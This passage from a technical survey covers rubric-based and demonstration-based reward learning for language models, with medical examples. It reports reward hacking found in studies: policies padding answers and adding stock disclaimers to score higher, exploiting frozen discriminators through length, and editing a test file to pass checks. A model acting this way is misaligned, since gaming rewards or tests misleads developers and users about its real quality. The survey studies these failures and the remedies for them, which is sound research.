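On a scale from 1 to 7, judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more false claims. The loss in overall quality was about twice as large with the weaker grader.

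The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding a fault. Criteria that check for false statements made up just 3.6% of the weight. If an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the reward and a 10% chance of being false, it adds 1 percentage point to the reward on average and subtracts at most 0.36. If a single criterion covers all false statements, errors after the first don't lower the reward further.

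Stock phrases raise the reward in the same way. The share of criteria met for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose from 25.6% to 60.4% during training, while the judges' rating for safety fell slightly.

Rubrics may include more criteria than a good answer needs to meet. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. Some of the missing content may be important, but a policy rewarded for all 30 will learn to write much more than a doctor would. ClinAlign's drafting instructions also specify criteria in "positive, additive form", which encourages the same tendency to write more.

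This evidence is limited because the judges are language models that were told to pay special attention to false claims, and because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They present the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the loss of quality as a correlation. On HealthBench, where physicians' rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points rather than 1.02. This is consistent with the imbalance causing the loss, although HealthBench's questions also differ.

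### Remedies under test

Changing the grader has produced the clearest results of any remedy so far. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader kept the exploitation rate from rising. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers still use weak graders.

A cheaper safeguard is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy answer each prompt with the rubric in view, then measure how probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric:

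gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the criteria what it would write with them. When the gap stops closing or widens, training has stopped helping. In all four runs, the best point by this measure was within 100 steps of the panel's best point, while the training reward was still rising at or near the end. But the measure can't detect a bad rubric. With the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

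Other work changes how the reward is computed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with fixed programs where possible, shows the grader only the text it needs for each criterion, and handles critical violations such as repetitive text separately. Zheng and colleagues' evaluation score could discourage scattered partial credit, because it gives nothing for the first nine criteria met and equal credit for each one after that. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria but scored only 17.8 to 32.9 out of 100. If the score were used as a training reward, a policy whose answers all met fewer than ten criteria would have nothing to learn from.

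Developers can also add criteria that penalise known exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2025), whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to score higher until the rubric penalised this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits. It notes that negative criteria and rubrics updated during training can reduce hacking but don't show when it is happening. To study detection, it introduces a testbed where researchers plant a known bias in the grader and check whether the policy finds it.

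Any remedy for reward hacking can appear to work only because it slows learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by tracking both the reward on the full rubric and the gap between the training grader and a stronger one. If a method narrows the gap only because the policy has learned less, the full-rubric reward will be lower too.

### Rubrics compared with pairwise preferences

A rubric can show that a physician preferred one answer about sleep because it included a referral for apnoea, whereas a pairwise label shows only the preference. A tidy layout earns no reward unless a criterion mentions it. The weights specify how much each quality matters, which noiseless comparisons can't reveal, and a veto can stop an answer's completeness from making up for a safety failure. Developers can also examine the criteria, weights and vetoes before training. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example,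 could count how much weight went to avoiding faults, which can't be done with preference labels.

Written criteria don't settle how much each prompt should count relative to the others. Dividing by the total weight gives every prompt a maximum reward of 1, so a perfect answer about jet lag gets the same reward as a perfect answer about chest pain. Developers could give urgent prompts more weight, but they would have to choose how much. Physicians also still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

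Pairwise comparison lets a physician reject a dangerous answer without having foreseen the danger, whereas the people writing a rubric have to think of it in advance. If nobody thinks of apnoea while writing the criteria for a question about sleep, a policy can get full marks for answers that include no question about snoring. Developers who train on rubrics therefore still need physicians to compare some of the resulting answers without seeing the criteria.

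## Inferring the reward from expert demonstrations

Comparing answers and writing rubrics are extra tasks for physicians, but their ordinary work already produces many replies to patients, notes and reports. Each of these texts is a *demonstration*, an expert's own answer. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations by looking for one under which the expert's behaviour scores well. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that scores well under a given reward.

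A reward that gives the expert's answers high scores is not enough, because a reward that gives every answer a high score does the same. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore look for the reward whose optimal policy would have been most likely to write what the expert wrote. By the formula for the optimal policy, this means maximising the average over the demonstrations of

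r(x, expert's answer)/β − log Z(x)

Raising every score by the same amount raises both terms equally, so it doesn't improve the fit. The fit improves only if the expert's answers score higher relative to the answers the optimal policy would otherwise write. Finding those answers requires sampling from a policy, and the policy changes whenever the reward does. Most recent methods therefore train the reward and the policy together.

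### The adversarial form

Ho and Ermon introduced the basic procedure in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning. It adds a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert and not from the policy. Their original reward was −log(1 − D), but several later methods use the log-odds instead. In that version, training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to the prompts that the expert answered.
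2. The discriminator trains on these answers and the demonstrations to tell them apart.
3. Each of the policy's answers receives the reward log(D/(1 − D)), the log-odds that the expert wrote it.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable, usually with a KL penalty.

Suppose that the expert gives answer y with probability p_E and the policy gives it with probability π. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of answers from each, it does best on y by maximising p_E · log D + π · log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p_E/D = π/(1 − D), so

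reward = log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p_E/π)

The table applies this to the sleep question.

| Answer | Expert | Policy | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about snoring | 70% | 10% | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| List of habits | 25% | 80% | 0.24 | −1.16 |
| Nightly sleeping pill | 5% | 10% | 0.33 | −0.69 |

The sleeping pill scores higher than the list, although the expert recommends it only a fifth as often. The reward measures how much the policy underuses or overuses an answer compared with the expert, not how good the answer is.

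The reward still works as a training signal. If the current policy is also the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by p_E/π, which gives the expert's 70%, 25% and 5%. The discriminator then can't distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's, so every reward is zero. At β = 0.5, optimisation overshoots, and the policy asks about snoring 98% of the time. The next discriminator corrects this by giving that answer a reward of −0.34 and the list 2.77.

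### Fine-tuning on the same answers

With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, supervised fine-tuning would also reach the expert's percentages. The methods differ when the model cannot match the expert exactly. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, show that fine-tuning minimises KL(p_E ‖ π), which is large when the policy rarely writes something the expert often writes. They show that adversarial training with the log-odds reward instead minimises KL(π ‖ p_E), which is large when the policy often writes something the expert rarely writes.

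Suppose that experts divide almost equally between two good kinds of answer and give a muddled mixture of the two only 0.1% of the time. A small model can either give each good kind 30% of the time and the mixture 40% of the time, or give one good kind 98% of the time and the other good kind and the mixture 1% each. Fine-tuning favours the first policy because its divergence from the experts is lower (0.50 against 1.61). Adversarial training measures divergence differently and favours the second (0.64 against 2.09). In medicine, losing one of two good answers reduces variety but is usually better than giving muddled advice to 40% of patients.

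Fine-tuning also trains the model only to continue the expert's text. In use, the model continues its own text, including mistakes the expert would not have made, and it has not been trained to recover from them. Adversarial training instead scores complete answers that the policy has written, but it takes more computing power, and training two networks against each other can be unstable.

### Quality or authorship

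Sun and van der Schaar tested a simpler version in which the discriminator trains once and then selects among drafts. GPT-4 acted as the expert, answering prompts from the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of Anthropic's dataset. They tried to improve two much weaker models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness.

A discriminator trained on the obvious contrast, between the expert's answers and the initial model's, will reward any difference that helps tell them apart, including phrasing and format. Suppose that the expert opens 60% of its answers with a stock phrase that the initial model uses 2% of the time. The phrase adds log(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 to the reward, while asking about snoring adds 1.95. If the phrase and the question occur independently within each set of answers, an answer with only the phrase scores 2.3 and an answer with only the question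 scores 1.0. Optimisation would then teach the policy to use the expert's phrase before it taught the policy to ask about snoring.

Sun and van der Schaar compared three pairs of answer sets: the initial model's and the expert's, the fine-tuned model's and the expert's, and the initial model's and the fine-tuned model's. They expected the third pair to work best because both sets come from versions of one model, and it did when they measured quality with publicly available reward models. This is only a partial remedy, since fine-tuning also copies the expert's mannerisms.

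The researchers then used this reward to choose among the fine-tuned model's drafts. They used GPT-4 to compare these choices with those made using a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |
| Demonstration reward against fine-tuned model | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
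| Preference reward against fine-tuned model | 49% / 26% / 25% | 94% / 4% / 2% |

The demonstration reward won on harmlessness and lost narrowly on helpfulness, which is a good result for a method that used no preference labels. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. If it rates text in its own style more highly, the comparison is biased toward the reward learned from its demonstrations.

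### PARED: a reward over eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that limits what the discriminator can detect by reducing each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer can read the weight on each of its 44 terms. The reward is log D, which ranks answers in the same order as the log-odds but levels off for answers that already look like the expert's.

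When the policy's averages for all 44 terms match the expert's, this discriminator can do no better than chance. Differences that the features don't capture therefore have no effect on the reward. For example, two replies about sleep could have the same length, topics and scores even though only one includes a question about snoring.

GPT-5.1 wrote the expert demonstrations, although the paper's title implies human experts. It answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset twice, once with instructions for adult users and once with stricter instructions for child users, which made 4,000 demonstrations. Each audience had its own discriminator, so the same feature could count differently for adults and children. A single policy served both audiences and received the intended audience as an input.

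The discriminators were good at recognising the expert, GPT-5.1. They scored its answer above one from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They were much less useful for choosing among 16 drafts from GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen draft beat a random one in 54% of decided comparisons for adults, which could be chance, and 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the drafts were too similar, and ranking answers by one author is also a different task from recognising an author.

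Reinforcement learning produced larger gains, with the discriminator refitted as the policy changed. The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the original. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and the percentages exclude pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted.

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
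| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Average of the two Gemma scores as reward | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the Gemma scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

PARED was most useful after fine-tuning, when it improved the answers for both audiences. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 65.5%, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

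It is less clear how much the demonstrations contributed to the reward, because two of the eight features are themselves AI feedback scores. Without fine-tuning first, PARED did no better than a reward that averaged those two scores and ignored the demonstrations. After fine-tuning, PARED did much better than the averaged reward, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied useful information about how to combine the features. But the order reversed with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the averaged reward reached 75.9% and PARED 61.8%, and PARED's gain over fine-tuning came almost entirely from the children's answers.

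PARED's explanation of its success is also incomplete. In runs that started from the original Qwen model, the distance between the policy's features and the expert's fell by 69%. In runs that started from the fine-tuned model, which won more comparisons, the distance increased. Closer resemblance to the expert therefore cannot fully explain the judge's preference.

### Learning to reason from demonstrations

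Many expert answers record a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Fine-tuning on such answers does little to help a model solve hard problems, but a learned reward scores only the answer, so the model can try out its own reasoning.

Cai and colleagues use a *critic* that compares an expert's answer with the policy's and either identifies the expert's or outputs a tie. An ordinary discriminator scores one answer at a time, and once the policy is nearly as good as the expert, its judgments are no better than chance and its rewards become noise. Comparing the two answers and allowing ties makes the rewards steadier. In mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% with this critic and 36.9% with one that scored answers singly.

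Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from demonstrations that include reasoning and try to stop the discriminator from judging solutions by who wrote them. Their positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. Their negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. Both sets contain both writing styles, so style is a poor way to tell the sets apart. The discriminator can give a single score at the end of the solution, or a score at every fifteenth token or every token.

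The table compares these learned rewards with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues. The others come from Fanconi and colleagues and show the best of their three scoring schemes.

| Questions and model | Fine-tuning | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown number puzzles, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepMath, Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% |
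| MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4% | 67.1% |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Learned rewards have a clear advantage in mathematics, but a reward from an answer checker still did better, at 57.7% on the puzzles and 66.2% on DeepMath. Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poems, for which no checker exists. GPT-5 preferred the poem by the model trained with a learned reward to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model.

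MedReason, a set of medical questions, is the closest of these tests to clinical work. None of the three differences on it exceeds the measurement uncertainty. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions helped in all nine medical settings, by 0.1 to 5.8 percentage points. Language models wrote the expert reasoning and doctors checked its quality, so the reward did not come from physicians' own reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, but it sorts solutions by whether they match the expert's final answer, which works much like an answer key. Open questions from patients have no final answer to match, so their solutions could not be sorted this way.

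### What refreshing the discriminator prevents

Advocates of adversarial training argue that it resists reward hacking because the reward changes with the policy. In ordinary RLHF, a policy that finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates can produce it indefinitely. In adversarial training, that kind of answer appears mostly among the policy's samples, so retraining the discriminator soon lowers the score for such answers.

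Two direct comparisons support this argument. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. When they froze the discriminator, the policy began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator.

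Wiliński and colleagues traced a similar failure to the positive weight their first discriminator had learned to give length. When they froze that discriminator and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model against it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, that growth adds about 2.4 to the discriminator's log-odds, ignoring interactions with other features. The discriminator eventually scored the policy's answers above the expert's in 92% of pairs. When they refreshed the discriminator instead, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

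| Discriminator after fine-tuning | Eight features | Seven features, without length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refreshed | 85.8% | 84.6% |

In the table, refreshing made a large difference to win rates only when the discriminator could see length. Removing the feature beforehand worked almost as well, but a developer would have to know which feature to remove.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations can stop a model from exploiting a flawed verifiable reward. Their model had to solve number puzzles by writing a program, but it could also edit the test file that checked the program. They multiplied the test result by the discriminator's score, D, so an answer needed both to pass and to resemble the demonstrations. With the test result alone as reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty.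 With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1% by the end, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

This result is more impressive because 10% of the demonstrations cheated too, so exact imitation would have left the rate at 10%. If the policy cheats with probability h, the log-odds for cheating are log(0.1/h), which is positive until the policy cheats as often as the expert. A refreshed discriminator stops the policy from taking a habit further than the expert does, but it does not correct a bad habit that the expert has.

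Refreshing the discriminator also fails for reasons unrelated to the expert's faults. When Damani and colleagues let the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as each network adapted to the other. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier. Fanconi and colleagues also refreshed their discriminator, but in some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the discriminator scored every token. With per-token scoring, Qwen2.5 reached 38.4% on GSM8K, far below its result with fine-tuning. Even Ye and colleagues chose which version of their model to report only from those whose answers had an acceptable length.

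A refreshed discriminator can also stop detecting faults that the policy no longer shows, which allows them to return. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues keep old answers in the critic's training data. Without them, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly uses a persistent set of comparisons to stabilise the reward.

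### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Comparisons leave the size of reward gaps undetermined, and demonstrations can leave even the order of the answers undetermined. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an expert who gives answer y with probability p_E has the reward

r(x, y) = β log(p_E/π_ref) + a shift that depends only on the prompt

Recovering r requires assuming a reference policy for the expert. If the reference policy is the one in the first table, the sleeping pill scores 0.47 higher than the list of habits at β = 1. If it gives all three answers equal probability, the list scores 1.61 higher than the pill. Both rewards fit the expert's answers perfectly. The demonstrations don't determine β either, since doubling both β and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

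This ambiguity does little harm if the only aim is to copy the expert on similar prompts, because every one of these rewards, paired with its own reference policy and β, produces the same behaviour. It matters when a developer uses the reward elsewhere. Suppose a physician writes three-sentence replies. Under one reward that fits, short replies are better for patients, while under another, thorough replies are better but the physician has no time to write them. For a language model, which can write a long reply in seconds, the two rewards favour different replies.

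Some learned rewards transfer to other models and question sets. Fanconi and colleagues trained rewards on each of three question sets with two different models, then used them to choose among a third model's solutions. This improved accuracy for all 18 combinations of reward and question set. But every question had a correct answer, and a reward that scores sound steps highly in arithmetic may well do the same in medicine. Transfer seems less likely where experts' answers reflect their habits or working conditions.

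### Clinical dialogue and notes

Almost no published work seems to use IRL to infer a reward from physicians' own conversations or notes. Older clinical research applied IRL to treatment decisions recorded as numbers, such as doses and ventilator settings, not to text.

Related projects get their rewards in other ways. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question simulated patients, has another language model score each turn on five weighted dimensions. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses a hand-written formula that combines the correctness of a diagnosis with how much of the available imaging evidence the model consulted. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) trains on a score label for each step of a note. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) is closer to learning from demonstrations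 because it uses what clinicians wrote, but it extracts preferences from the text instead of treating it as a demonstration. It describes this use of clinical narratives as largely unexplored.

IRL is appealing here because hospitals already hold the text, and Sun and van der Schaar point out that hospitals could train on it locally without showing private records to outside annotators. But the authorship problem would probably be severe, because physicians' notes are full of abbreviations and local conventions that no language model would produce unprompted. In medical DPO, contrasting experts' reference answers with a model's own answers has already taught models style, and a discriminator would have the same easy cues.

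Physicians also know things that the text leaves out. Suppose a doctor can see from the records that 70% of the patients who complain of poor sleep have already been checked for apnoea, and asks only the other 30% about snoring. A policy that sees only the patients' messages, and cannot tell the two groups apart, could match the doctor's rate by asking a random 30%. It would then miss 70% of the patients who needed the question, and the discriminator, which sees the same messages, would not detect the error. Omissions from notes and reports are just as ambiguous, as the enlarged hearts missing from radiologists' reports showed.

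Giving the policy and the discriminator the same records that the doctor had would help with the missing information. To reduce the problem of style, hospitals could adapt Fanconi and colleagues' corrupted solutions by contrasting a physician's note with a copy that has one clinical fact changed. They could also contrast a trainee's draft with the supervisor's corrected version. The two texts would then share most of their wording, and the supervisor's changes would be better evidence of clinical judgement than the difference between a doctor's prose and a language model's.
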